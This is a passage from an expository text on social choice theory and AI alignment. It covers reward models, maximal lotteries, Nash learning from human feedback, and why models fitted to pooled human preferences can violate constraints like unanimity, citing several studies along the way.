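Defenders of reward models can reply that annotators often agree, and that the fitted rewards are then sound estimates of the rewards they share. If everyone has the same underlying rewards and differs only through random error, the Bradley–Terry model is correct, and the fitted rewards converge to the true ones as comparisons accumulate. An output with a higher true reward then has a better chance of winning against every possible opponent, so cycles can't occur. It also has a higher Borda score whatever outputs the developer samples, so duplicates do no harm.

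Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the rewards order outputs by average utility even when people don't fully agree, as long as their deviations from the average are independent across outputs and have the same distribution for each output, and that distribution meets a mild condition. Many factual and technical questions may come close to meeting these conditions.

The condition fails when an output matters far more to some people than to others. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The few who qualify need the information badly. A reward model trained on everyone's comparisons scores answers higher when they leave the grant out, although including it would give higher average utility.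 Siththaranjan and colleagues also note that giving strong preferences more weight isn't always better, because catering to the people with the most extreme views can be dangerous.

Pooled data can also conflict because annotators followed different instructions. In one of Anthropic's datasets, some annotators picked the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on both, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness preferred the harmful answer to a safe one 52% of the time, compared with 4% for the model trained on harmlessness and 25% for the model trained on both.

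They also developed reward models that can help detect such conflicts without knowing who gave which label. These models predict a range of possible scores for each output instead of a single score. In one version, differences between outputs explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the combined data. This kind of drop can warn a developer that a single reward is hiding a real disagreement. Judging each output by the low end of its range also made the models more cautious. In another version, this reduced the preference for harmful answers from 32% to 13% without making the model any worse at recognizing helpful ones.

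## Choosing by lottery

Strong training on a reward model makes a language model give the top-scoring answer almost every time, even when that answer's lead is as narrow as C's over B among the 23 voters. A lottery gives each of several alternatives a stated chance of being chosen. Language models can run a lottery easily because they already choose their words partly at random.

In a lottery, the random draw is the decision. By contrast, a designer who samples 9,370 rankings to estimate an election result wants to know what the whole population would choose, and a larger sample makes mistakes rarer. Drawing one of the 23 voters at random and adopting that person's first choice is a well-known lottery rule called random dictatorship. It selects an option other than the plurality winner, B, 14 times out of 23, but this is not a mistake because the draw is not an estimate of the plurality winner.

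### Drawing one voter

Under random dictatorship, each alternative's chance of winning equals its share of first-place votes. For the 23 voters, that is 8/23 for A, 9/23 for B and 6/23 for C. A ballot affects the result only if it is drawn, and then it alone determines the winner, so no voter can gain by naming an alternative other than their true favourite.

Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, asked which other rules have this property. He considered all rules that use rankings without ties to assign each alternative a probability of being chosen. Such a rule is strategy-proof if no voter can ever get a lottery with higher expected utility by misreporting, however strong or weak their preferences are. Gibbard proved that every strategy-proof rule chooses at random among simpler rules, each of which either uses only one ballot or limits the result to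 a fixed pair of alternatives.

For example, a designer could draw two alternatives at random and hold a majority vote between them. With the 23 voters, this gives each alternative a one-third chance of winning. But if everyone prefers X to both Y and Z, the draw can still pit Y against Z, and one of them then wins. If we require that an alternative never wins when everyone prefers some other one to it, then with three or more alternatives the only strategy-proof rules are random choices among dictators. The uniform draw is the only one of these that treats all voters equally, as *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) notes.

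Random dictatorship gives minorities their proportional share, as Feffer and colleagues found, but it ignores how voters rank the alternatives below their first choice. A wins 35% of the time, although more voters rank it last than any other alternative. If 10% of voters ranked X first and the other 90% ranked it last, X would still win 10% of the time.

It can also miss a compromise that everyone would prefer. Suppose half the voters rank XYZ and half rank ZYX, and everyone values their favourite at 1, Y at 0.8 and their last choice at 0. The draw gives each voter an expected value of 0.5, while choosing Y with certainty would give everyone 0.8. Gibbard proved that with three or more alternatives, a strategy-proof rule that always avoids such losses must make one fixed voter the dictator. He called all the mixtures in his theorem "grossly defective" ways of making community decisions.

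*The Manipulation of Social Choice Mechanisms that Do Not Leave "Too Much" to Chance* (Barbera, 1977) proved that if a rule respects unanimity and doesn't leave "too much" to chance, it is either dictatorial or open to manipulation. A designer who wants a better lottery therefore has to accept some opportunities for people to misreport their rankings.

### A lottery that no alternative beats

Maximal lotteries, which Kreweras considered in 1965 and Peter Fishburn proposed independently in 1984, use the pairwise margins. The margins define a game in which two players each name an alternative without knowing the other's choice. The player whose alternative wins the majority contest receives the margin from the other player. The table shows the row player's payoffs for the 23 voters' rankings.

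| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | −7 |
| B | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 7 | −3 | 0 |

A player who always names the same alternative loses to anyone who notices. A maximal lottery is a way of choosing at random that never loses on average, whatever the opponent does. Let a, b and c be the chances of naming A, B and C. The average payoffs are

- −b + 7c against A
- a − 3c against B
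- −7a + 3b against C

All three are zero if b = 7c and a = 3c. Since the chances must add up to 1, this gives 3/11 for A, 7/11 for B and 1/11 for C.

The lottery's average margin is zero against each opponent. Against A, it loses by 1 vote with probability 7/11 and wins by 7 with probability 1/11. Against B, it wins by 1 with probability 3/11 and loses by 3 with probability 1/11. Against C, it loses by 7 with probability 3/11 and wins by 3 with probability 7/11. The average is therefore also zero against an opponent who chooses at random. By contrast, the lottery from random dictatorship loses to C by about 1.3 votes on average.

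According to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015), a maximal lottery always exists, and it is unique if the number of voters is odd. Linear programming, a standard method for problems made up of linear equations and inequalities, finds one in polynomial time. For twenty alternatives, the program has only twenty unknown probabilities and one inequality per alternative. Kemeny's rule uses the same table but is NP-hard to compute.

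If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets all the probability. An alternative gets none if it loses every contest or if everyone ranks it below the same other alternative. Adding an exact copy of an alternative doesn't change the other alternatives' chances. When the language model writes C in two wordings that voters like equally, A and B keep their chances and the two wordings share C's 1/11, whereas the same duplication changed the winner under a reward model. Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies can still change the lottery, however similar they are.

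Brandl and colleagues prove that maximal lotteries are the only rule in a broad class that meets two consistency conditions. First, if the rule gives two separate groups the same lottery, it must give the combined group that lottery too. Second, when an alternative comes in several variants, the rule must divide the alternative's probability among them in the same proportions as if voters were choosing only among those variants. No deterministic rule meets both conditions.

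Still, the choice between two alternatives can depend heavily on a third. If C becomes unavailable, A beats B by 12 votes to 11 and is certain to be chosen, although B was more than twice as likely as A to be chosen before. Removing an alternative leaves the lottery unchanged only if that alternative had no chance of being chosen.

Voters can also gain by misreporting. If one of the four ACB voters reports ABC, B's margin over C grows from 3 to 5 and the lottery becomes 5/13 for A, 7/13 for B and 1/13 for C. The chance of A, this voter's favourite, rises from 27% to 38%, and the chance of B, their last choice, falls from 64% to 54%. Voters can't gain this way when the true rankings produce a Condorcet winner.

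Maximal lotteries don't give minorities a proportional share, either. With two alternatives and a 51% majority, the majority's choice always wins, while random dictatorship would let the minority win 49% of the time. Maximal lotteries also don't guarantee a compromise between the XYZ and ZYX voters. The two groups are the same size, so every pairwise contest is a tie and every lottery is maximal.

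### Approaching the lottery with an urn

Brandl and Brandt (2021), in *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making*, found a way to approach a maximal lottery without a profile, a pairwise table or a linear program. It uses an urn full of balls, each labelled with one alternative:

1. A randomly chosen voter draws two balls at random and says which label they prefer.
2. That alternative is the group's decision for this round.
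3. The voter puts the preferred label on the other ball as well and returns both to the urn.
4. In a small share r of rounds, called the mutation rate, no voter takes part. Someone instead draws one ball and gives it a label chosen at random from all the alternatives.

For the guarantee, the designer first chooses how close the urn's contents should be to a maximal lottery and in what share of rounds they must be that close. The conditions are as follows:

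- The mutation rate must be above zero but no higher than some limit, which depends on the voters' preferences and the chosen tolerances.
- The number of balls must be large enough for that mutation rate.
- The urn can start with any mix of labels.

If preferences stay fixed, then with probability 1 the contents are as close as required in at least the chosen share of rounds in the long run. The distribution of decisions also comes close to a maximal lottery. After enough rounds, the probability of falling short of the chosen share shrinks exponentially.

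The mutation rate can't be zero because a label that disappeared from the urn could never return, and eventually only one would be left. If the rate is too low for the number of balls, the urn still holds a single label most of the time. Mutation also steadies the process. With the 23 voters, too many A balls help C, too many C balls help B, and too many B balls help A. In an idealized urn with infinitely many balls, the contents would circle around the maximal lottery forever without mutation, but with it they settle close to that lottery.

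The urn works quickly when there is a clear winner. Brandl and Brandt simulated 900 voters with an alternative that beat each of its two rivals by 600 votes to 300, using 50 balls and a mutation rate of 2%. From round 177 on, that alternative was on at least 90% of the balls in all but three rounds, and by then only 160 voters had answered a question. Cycles take many more balls and rounds. One simulation of a cycle among three alternatives used 5,000 balls and 500,000 rounds, and another with four alternatives used 50,000 balls and ten million rounds.

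Every round produces a decision, so a group using the urn may make many poor decisions before the urn's contents settle. A voter who cares only about the current round does best by answering honestly, but one who thinks ahead may be able to influence later rounds by answering dishonestly.

Relabelling is essential in Brandl and Brandt's urn because it changes the opponents an alternative faces as winning labels spread. If the urn always held equal numbers of each label, an alternative's chance of winning a round would rise with its Borda score. A reward model likewise scores each output by its record against a fixed set of opponents.

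### Nash learning from human feedback

A language model gives each possible answer to a prompt some probability, so it is itself a lottery. Nash learning from human feedback trains it to be a lottery that no rival model beats. Developers first fit a preference model, which predicts how likely a random person is to prefer one answer to another. Unlike a reward model, the preference model can represent a cycle. Developers then look for the language model whose answers do best in these comparisons against its strongest possible opponent. The method is named after this goal, a Nash equilibrium of the game between the language model and its opponent.

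For a single prompt with a finite list of answers and no penalty for changing the model's behaviour, the goal is exactly a maximal lottery. If the 23 voters are the annotators and A, B and C are answers, the trained model writes B 64% of the time, A 27% and C 9%.

Nobody can write out the margins for all possible answers, so developers use self-play. Training compares the model's answers with answers from its current or earlier versions and shifts the model towards those that win. Halpern and colleagues report that several recent training methods follow this pattern.

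*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves the link with maximal lotteries and tests it in controlled experiments. Models trained this way followed majority preferences better than models trained with standard RLHF, and handled cycles and irrelevant alternatives better. Cycles can cause problems for standard RLHF even when the alternatives are balanced. Suppose three people rank three colours so that each colour beats one other by two votes to one. The ideal rewards are equal, but random variation in training will probably raise one slightly, and further training then pushes the model towards that colour. The maximal lottery chooses each colour with probability one third.

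In practice, developers also penalize the model for moving far from its earlier behaviour. The game still has exactly one equilibrium, but it lies closer to the starting model. Halpern and colleagues report that Nash learning keeps its optimal distortion, the worst-case loss of average usefulness, for any starting model and any strength of penalty. This loss is measured against the most useful model that stays at least as close to the starting model. The distortion of reward models can become far worse under such a penalty. All these results concern the equilibrium, but training may stop short of it or rely on a preference model that predicts people's choices badly.

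### Grave decisions and fairness after the draw

Many people would object to leaving a serious decision to chance. Brandl and colleagues expect that a lottery for the US presidency would be highly controversial, and that many would see it as a failure of deliberative democracy. They find chance easier to accept when a small group repeatedly votes on where to meet. Feffer and colleagues suggest that the ethics of self-driving cars may be too important to settle by the preferences of one randomly chosen person.

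That is a strong objection to random dictatorship, which leaves almost every election to chance. It is weaker against maximal lotteries, which use chance only when there is no Condorcet winner. A car that can only swerve or stay on course has two options, so a maximal lottery follows the majority unless the vote is tied. Chance plays a larger part when there are more options. Brandl and colleagues cite simulations with 15 voters in which a Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three alternatives but only 59% of the time with fifty, and a language model can write far more than fifty answers.

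Defenders of lotteries can add that a fixed rule may also be arbitrary when the majorities form a cycle. If the 23 voters decide by a series of two-way votes, whoever sets the order picks the winner. This is a good reason to prefer a lottery to an arbitrary order, but it doesn't show that a lottery is better than maximin or Kemeny, which choose B for reasons that a designer can state and defend in advance.

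Another objection is that a fair chance before the draw doesn't make the result fair. If the draw picks A, 15 of the 23 voters would rather have C. If it picks B, 12 would rather have A, and if it picks C, 13 would rather have B. But because of the cycle, any rule that picks one of the three leaves a majority that prefers another, so the objection isn't specific to lotteries. It is stronger against random dictatorship, which can leave 90% of people with their last choice even when a Condorcet winner exists.

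Lotteries work better when the stakes are small and the decision is repeated. Coworkers who draw a lunch venue every day will each get their way sometimes, and Brandl and colleagues point out that nobody has to keep track of whose turn it is. If a decision is made only once, cautious people may reasonably prefer a guaranteed outcome to a lottery that is better on average. Repetition also can't make up for a draw that leads to someone's death.

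A group can sometimes avoid the draw. Brandl and colleagues note that the chances can also serve as shares of something divisible, such as time or money. The 23 voters could give 3/11 of a budget to project A, 7/11 to B and 1/11 to C. A chatbot that answers the same question a million times would divide its answers in roughly the same proportions, but each user would get only one. About 91,000 users would get C, and if C were dangerous advice, its low probability would not protect them.

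## Why a fitted aggregate cannot guarantee a constraint

A group that considers C dangerous may want to rule it out completely, however many people vote for it. This requirement is a constraint, a condition that the collective decision must meet in every case. A claim about averages is much weaker, because a model that agrees with the majority in 95% of cases may still choose C in some of the other 5%.

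Constraints come in several kinds:

- Properties of the rule connect the votes to the result. Unanimity, for example, requires the collective result to rank A above B if every voter does. Neutrality requires that renaming the alternatives changes nothing but the names in the result.
- Forbidden choices exclude certain results, such as C, or a combination of decisions that contradict one another.
- Quotas limit how many or how often. A town may have money for at most two of three projects, or a food charity may have to send a third of its donations to the poorest areas.

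Each kind of constraint takes different information to check. A single result is enough to show a forbidden choice, but checking a quota on donations requires the record of every donation. Checking unanimity takes the votes as well as the result, and checking neutrality means running the rule again with the options' names swapped.

A constraint can fail because the voters don't support it, because the voting rule violates it even though every voter supports it, or because the fitting violates it even though the voters support it and the rule satisfies it.

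The simplest way for a constraint to fail is for the votes not to support it. The Borda rule elects C from the 23 voters' rankings, and a reward model fitted to their comparisons gives C the highest reward. If the group has forbidden C, it still comes first without any error in the calculation, because the votes don't include the prohibition. Collecting more votes from the same population would only make C's victory more certain. A unanimity constraint can't fail for lack of support, because it applies only where all the voters agree.

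### Consistent voters with an inconsistent result

A well-known example of voting that breaks a constraint comes from the law. A defendant is liable for breach of contract if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. Three judges vote on each question separately:

| | Valid contract? | Contract broken? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
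| Judge 3 | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge applies the law correctly, but the majority's three answers are inconsistent with the law. The court finds that there was a contract and that the defendant broke it, but also finds that the defendant is not liable.

*The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (Grandi, 2014) shows that Condorcet cycles have the same structure. The constraint is that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. All 23 voters satisfy it, but the majority preferences violate it.

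Quotas can also fail to guarantee a constraint. *Lifting Integrity Constraints* (Endriss, 2015) gives an example in which a town can afford at most two of three projects. One voter wants the museum and the school, another wants the museum and the metro, and the third wants the school and the metro. Each voter keeps to the budget, but each project gets two of the three votes, so the town approves all three.

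The result can even be a combination that nobody chose. Grandi describes 13 voters who elect a House, a Senate and a governor. They all agree that if the Republicans win the House, they should also win at least one of the other offices, and every ballot follows this rule. The Republicans win the House 7 to 6, but the Democrats win the Senate and the governorship by the same margin, so the overall result breaks the rule.

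In *Lifting Integrity Constraints in Binary Aggregation*, Grandi and Endriss identify exactly which constraints majority voting on yes-or-no questions preserves when the number of voters is odd and at least three. They write a constraint as a list of statements of the form "at least one of these answers holds". If the constraint can be written with at most two answers in each statement, the majority result satisfies it whenever every ballot does. Otherwise, some set of permissible ballots produces a forbidden result.

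The rule "at most one of the three projects" can be written as three short statements: no museum or no school, no museum or no metro, and no school or no metro. Majority voting therefore preserves it. The rule "at most two of the three" means "no museum, or no school, or no metro", which cannot be split into shorter statements.

The proof has two halves:

1. Suppose the majority result violates "no museum or no school". Then a majority voted for the museum and a majority voted for the school. Two majorities of the same group always share at least one member, and that person's ballot violates the statement as well. If all the ballots are permissible, the result must be too.
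2. If the constraint needs a longer statement, some combination of three or more answers is forbidden, although dropping any one of the answers would make the rest permissible. Let three voters each give all of these answers but one, with a different exception for each voter. All three ballots are permissible, but every forbidden answer has the support of at least two of the three voters.

Raising the approval threshold can enforce a limit on how many projects are approved. Suppose a town can afford only two of three projects, and each of 23 voters supports at most two. They cast at most 46 votes in favour, but approving all three projects with 16 votes each would take 48, so a threshold of 16 keeps the town within its budget. Grandi and Endriss also show that a high threshold can break other constraints. If the town must approve at least one project, and each voter supports at least one,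 the threshold can't be higher than 8, so no single threshold guarantees both conditions.

More elaborate rules have similar trouble if they still settle each question separately. *Graph Aggregation* (Endriss and Grandi, 2016) describes Arrow's theorem in these terms. The constraint is that a ranking must be consistent, and such rules can fail to preserve this consistency even when every voter's ranking has it. A model that predicted every majority perfectly would have the same problem, because prediction errors don't cause these failures.

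### From low average loss to a broken constraint

Fitting can also break a constraint that the voters and the voting rule respect. The argument has three premises:

1. Fitting chooses the parameters with the lowest average loss over a finite sample of cases.
2. The cases share parameters, so changing the model's output in one case also changes it in others.
3. A constraint covers every case, including those outside the sample.

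It follows that the parameters with the lowest average loss can violate the constraint in some case.

The loss in the Bradley–Terry model illustrates the first premise. When the model scores the rejected answer at least as high as the preferred one, the loss on that comparison is at least 0.69. With an average loss of 0.07, the model can therefore still get up to about 10% of the comparisons wrong. To rule out any error among 100,000 comparisons, the average would have to be below about 0.000007, which is impossible when people disagree. If they split 60 to 40 on nearly every pair, no model can get its average loss much below 0.67, which is too high to rule out a mistake on the few pairs where everyone agrees.

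The second premise holds for any reward model that can score answers nobody has compared. Halpern and colleagues explain that each comparison pushes the fit both to score the preferred answer higher and to widen the gap between the two scores. If every answer has its own free score, the model can adjust one gap without changing unrelated ones. With shared parameters, adjusting one gap can change others, so a large improvement on many comparisons can outweigh a reversal on one.

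The third premise matters because two models can give the same outputs for every sampled case and differ elsewhere. Their losses are then identical, so fitting does not favour the one that satisfies the constraint.

### A reward model that reverses a unanimous preference

A single example is enough to prove that a fitted aggregate can violate a constraint. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, give one in which the violation happens inside the sample, with complete data. They study linear reward models, in which an answer's reward is a weighted sum of its features, and assume that voters also judge answers by such sums. They prove that for a broad class of loss functions, including the Bradley–Terry loss, there are answers and voters for which the best-fitting reward model reverses a preference that every voter shares.

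The proof uses three answers and a near-copy of each. In a numerical version, the two features have weights of 1 and 3 for 60% of the voters, and −1 and 0 for the other 40%.

| Answer | Features | Score for the 60% | Score for the 40% | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 2, 1 | 5 | −2 | 0.53 |
| P2 | 1.9, 1 | 4.9 | −1.9 | 0.51 |
| Q1 | 1, 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.31 |
| Q2 | 0.9, 1 | 3.9 | −0.9 | 0.29 |
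| R1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R2 | −0.1, 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.02 |

Everyone prefers R2 to R1. The larger group likes R2 because it has more of the second feature, and the smaller group likes it because it has less of the first. The two groups disagree about the other 14 pairs. If we fit the Bradley–Terry model to every voter's choice on all 15 pairs, the best weights are about 0.22 and 0.09, and R1 gets a higher reward than R2.

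R2 would rank first only if the second weight were more than twice the first. The disputed pairs prevent this. The P and Q answers differ only in the first feature, and the larger group wins those disputes, which pushes the first weight up. The P and Q answers also differ from the R answers much more than R1 differs from R2, so these larger differences have much more influence on the total loss.

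The larger group's own weights would be suitable, since they put R2 above R1 and agree with the majority on every other pair, but fitting doesn't select them because they give a higher total loss. More data wouldn't help, because the fit already uses every voter's answer to every question.

Replacing the individual answers with majority labels doesn't solve the problem. Ge and colleagues prove that no linear rule that uses only the majority's choice on each pair can always respect unanimity. They designed a replacement rule that always respects unanimity, but it also uses other information about the rankings.

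### One voter and three answers

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives an even smaller example, with a single voter who gives the two features weights of 0.5 and 1.

| Answer | Features | Voter's score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Y | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | −0.1, 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The voter prefers X to Z and Z to Y. The fit may use any two weights whose squares add up to 1. The voter's own weights, scaled to meet this condition, are 0.45 and 0.89. They rank all three answers correctly, with a total Bradley–Terry loss of 1.68. But weights of about 0.998 and 0.056 reduce the total to 1.34. They widen X's lead over the other two answers, which lowers the loss by 0.40, and they put Z below Y, which raises it by only 0.07. The best fit therefore contradicts the only voter on one of three comparisons.

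The limit on the weights forces a trade-off among the three losses. Without it, one could bring all three close to zero by multiplying the voter's own weights by a huge number. Hollender and Kraiczy explain that disagreement between voters has a similar effect without any explicit limit. If two voters disagree about a pair, a wide gap in the rewards produces a large loss for whichever voter it contradicts, so the fit keeps the weights small.

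They also reply to the objection that many annotators are hardly ever unanimous. Some developers ask for comparisons according to written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and one can treat each principle as a voter. Two or three such voters will often agree. Violating unanimity then means an answer can be more helpful and less toxic than another and still get a lower reward.

A natural remedy would be a more flexible model. Hollender and Kraiczy show that two extensions of linear rewards don't remove the problem:

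- The reward can be a polynomial in the features, of any fixed degree. Their counterexample for degree d has d(d + 1) + 2 answers, which is 112 answers for degree 10. Two thirds of the voters care only about the first feature and one third only about the second, and they agree on just one pair.
- The reward can come from a neural network with one hidden layer. For every fixed number of hidden units from two upwards, there is a limit on the size of the parameters for which unanimity can fail.

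In both proofs, there are enough answers to determine the best-fitting model near the pair on which everyone agrees, and that model orders the pair incorrectly. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, but they haven't proved it. Their proofs fix the model's size before constructing the data, so a larger model might handle the same data correctly. The theorems therefore don't show that large reward models often reverse unanimous preferences in practice.

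### Neural networks that imitate voting rules

Hornischer and Terzopoulou (2025), in *Learning How to Vote with Principles*, tested how well networks keep the properties of the voting rules they imitate. They generated artificial elections with up to 77 voters and seven alternatives and labelled each with its winners under plurality, Borda or Copeland. They then trained three types of network to predict the winners. All three rules satisfy anonymity and neutrality in every election, so a perfect imitation would too.

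The networks became good at picking the right winners but often broke neutrality. One network that imitated plurality gave the wrong result in 4.6% of elections but failed the neutrality test on 19.5% of the profiles. A network passed the test on a profile if its result followed the new names correctly under 50 random renamings of the alternatives. Two of the three types of network also violated anonymity, sometimes changing the winners when voters swapped places. The third type can't violate anonymity because it averages the voters' numerically encoded rankings before processing them further.

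The 4.6% is the share of profiles the network got wrong, while the 19.5% is the share on which it was inconsistent under at least one of 50 renamings. If its errors were independent across renamings, a network with 95.4% accuracy would get all 50 right on only about 9% of profiles. The network passed on 80.5%, so it had learned much of what neutrality requires. But it was still not neutral, because neutrality must hold on every profile.

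Although other properties suffered, none of the networks violated unanimity on any profile in the tests. This result is compatible with the theorems about linear rewards, because those theorems show what can happen on carefully constructed data, while the tests used random elections.

Hornischer and Terzopoulou then tried to teach the networks neutrality and anonymity by example. They took elections from the training data, renamed the alternatives or reordered the voters, and added the altered copies to the training data. This didn't reliably improve neutrality or anonymity compared with adding the same number of new elections, and for two of the three types of network it often made neutrality worse. The copies did reduce the need for new elections. When 90% of the examples were renamed copies, two types of network predicted the winners about as accurately as when all the examples were new.

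In a third experiment, they dropped the known voting rules and made violations of the properties part of the loss. They scored the resulting networks on five properties: anonymity, neutrality, unanimity, independence and electing any Condorcet winner. A standard network whose loss covered all of these except neutrality still failed the anonymity test on 22% of profiles and the neutrality test on 24%. Arrow's theorem explains why no network could satisfy all five properties everywhere, but it doesn't explain these failures, because many voting rules are both anonymous and neutral. Penalizing violations during training reduces their average number over the sampled elections but doesn't rule them out.

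### What testing can establish

A developer can test a fitted model on random cases before using it. Suppose 3,000 independent cases produce no violations. If the true violation rate were 0.1%, the chance of this result would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. The test therefore rules out rates above roughly 0.1% with 95% confidence, but the true rate could still be about that high, in which case a system that makes a million decisions would violate the constraint about 1,000 times.

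If a test on n random cases finds no violations, the upper limit on the violation rate is about 3/n at 95% confidence. Hornischer and Terzopoulou checked each property on 400 profiles, so even a perfect score for unanimity is compatible with a violation rate of up to about 0.75%. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about three million cases without a violation, and no finite number of random cases lowers it to zero.

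The limit also applies only to cases that resemble the test cases. If users ask different questions from the testers, or someone deliberately searches for an input that makes the system choose C, the test rate is weak evidence of the rate in use.

Testing can prove that a fitted model satisfies a constraint when there are few enough possible inputs to check them all. With 23 voters and three alternatives, a rule that uses only the number of voters with each ranking has 98,280 possible inputs. A computer can run the model on all of them and confirm that it never violates unanimity. With ten alternatives, there are far too many inputs to check, and possible written answers can't be listed completely.

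### When a fitted model does obey a constraint

Changing the argument's premises can restore a guarantee. If every answer has its own free score, answers share no parameters, so the second premise fails. If every pair is also compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by their Borda scores, as described earlier, and therefore respects unanimity. When every voter prefers A to B, anyone who prefers B to a third answer also prefers A to it. A therefore does at least as well as B against every other answer and beats B directly, so it has a higher Borda score. But free scores cover only the answers in the data, and developers need reward models mainly to score new answers from the language model.

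Fitting a separate linear model to each voter and averaging the weights also preserves unanimity, even for new answers. If every voter's weights score R2 above R1, the average weights do too. In the example with six answers, the average weights are 0.2 and 1.8, which give R2 a score of 0.07 and R1 a score of 0. The failure in that example therefore comes from fitting one model to the pooled comparisons. However, averaging guarantees unanimity only among the fitted models, which may misrepresent what the voters want.

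Better data can help as well. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that linear rewards fitted to pooled comparisons always respect unanimity under the following conditions:

- The differences between the features of the compared answers point equally often in every direction.
- All these differences have the same length.
- At least two voters have weights that point in different directions.
- The loss function meets some mild conditions, as the Bradley–Terry loss does.

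With such data, a voter's loss depends only on the length of the fitted weights and their angle to the voter's own weights. Suppose the fitted weights reversed a unanimous preference for one answer over another. Turning them towards the difference between the two answers, without changing their length, could then reduce their angle to every voter's weights. Every voter's loss would fall, so the original weights couldn't have been the best fit. The guarantee covers even pairs that nobody compared.

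Hollender and Kraiczy note that the differences can vary in length if their lengths follow the same distribution in every direction and for every voter. They also give an example where the directions are evenly spread but unanimity fails because differences are longer in some directions than in others. A developer can fix this by rescaling every difference to the same length. Covering all directions evenly may require weighting the comparisons or collecting new ones, which is likely to be hard when answers have thousands of features. The theorem also assumes unlimited comparisons, and it is an open question how many would be enough in practice.

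Even with these ideal data, the fitted reward doesn't follow every majority. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it should. If 51% of voters had one set of weights and 49% had another, a reward that followed every majority would have to match the direction of the larger group's weights exactly, and it would jump to the other group's direction if 2% of the voters changed sides.

Finally, a developer can choose a type of model that obeys the constraint whatever its parameters. A reward model, for example, can never produce a cycle. Networks that average the voters' inputs are anonymous before any training. Hornischer and Terzopoulou also made networks neutral by running each one on every renaming of the alternatives (at most 120 for five alternatives), restoring the original names, and averaging the outputs. The version that was both anonymous and neutral by design scored an average of 87.6% on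 the five properties, close to the 88.6% scored by the best of the known voting rules.

A fitted aggregate cannot guarantee a constraint because a low average loss on a sample does not imply that the constraint holds in every case. The model may still obey the constraint, or violations may be so rare that nobody ever sees one. But anyone who promises that the system will never choose C needs a further reason, such as a proof about the type of model and data, a check of every possible case, or a separate mechanism that blocks C before the system acts.

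## Ways to impose a constraint, and what they cost

A designer can impose a constraint when drawing up the list of alternatives, in the voting rule, in the training objective, or in a check on the output before the system acts. Removing forbidden options from the list or blocking them at the end always works, provided the system recognizes every forbidden option. A voting rule can guarantee that a constraint is met whatever the votes are. A penalty during training makes violations rarer but usually doesn't eliminate them.

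### Before or after the vote

Suppose the group forbids C. If it removes C before counting the 23 rankings, A beats B by 12 votes to 11. If it counts first and then removes C from the result, the Borda ranking CBA and the Kemeny ranking BCA both become BA, so B wins even though no one's preference between A and B has changed.

| Rule | Remove C, then vote | Vote, then strike C |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A | B |
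| Borda | A | B |
| Kemeny | A | B |
| Elimination voting | A | A |
| Random dictatorship | A 52%, B 48% | A 47%, B 53% |
| Maximal lottery | A 100% | A 30%, B 70% |

In the two lotteries, striking C means drawing again whenever C comes up. A chatbot does the same thing when it writes a new answer each time a filter blocks one.

Both orders guarantee that C is excluded, so the constraint gives no reason to prefer either. If the voters are saying what they want, removing C first seems right, because C is unavailable and 12 of them prefer A to B. If they are estimating which option is best, their opinions of C are also evidence about A and B. If voters again judge each pair correctly 60% of the time and all six rankings were equally likely beforehand, the votes on A and B alone give A about a 60% probability of being better. The complete rankings give B a 71% probability of being better, because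 B beats C and C beats A by wider margins than A beats B. A group that wants the most accurate of three summaries but can't publish C should therefore choose B.

In the averaged model of Noothigattu and colleagues, the order makes no difference under Borda or Copeland. Removing an alternative doesn't change the other scores, so B, which has the second-highest score, wins either way. B wins only because averaging has already reversed the narrow majority for A over B. A reward model fitted to all the comparisons also puts B second. To get A, a developer would have to drop every comparison that involves C and refit the model.

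Some constraints apply to combinations of decisions, so the list of options has to contain combinations. A town that can afford at most two of three projects can list the eight possible sets of projects, remove the set with all three, and vote on the other seven. The result always stays within budget, but each additional project doubles the list, and twenty projects give about a million sets.

### Quotas in a collective ranking

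Quotas often apply to the top of a ranking. Suppose a food charity has ranked six recipients in the order UVWXYZ, only X and Z are in poor areas, and the top three must include both. The charity can go down the list and take each recipient unless doing so would leave too few places to meet the quota. It takes U, skips V and W, takes X, skips Y, and takes Z. It then puts the chosen recipients first and keeps the original order within each group, which gives UXZVWY.

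No permitted ranking is closer to the original. If k recipients are chosen for the top k places, the number of pairs that change order is the sum of their original positions minus k(k + 1)/2. Here that is 1 + 4 + 6 − 6 = 5. The best choice therefore has the smallest sum of original positions, and the charity finds it in a single pass.

*Ranking and Rank Aggregation with Matroid Prefix Constraints* (Ando and Yokoi, 2026) covers every constraint that forms a matroid, a system of permitted sets in which this kind of selection always finds the best set. These constraints include minimum and maximum numbers for each group, quotas for both countries and continents, and the requirement that everyone chosen can fill a post they are eligible for.

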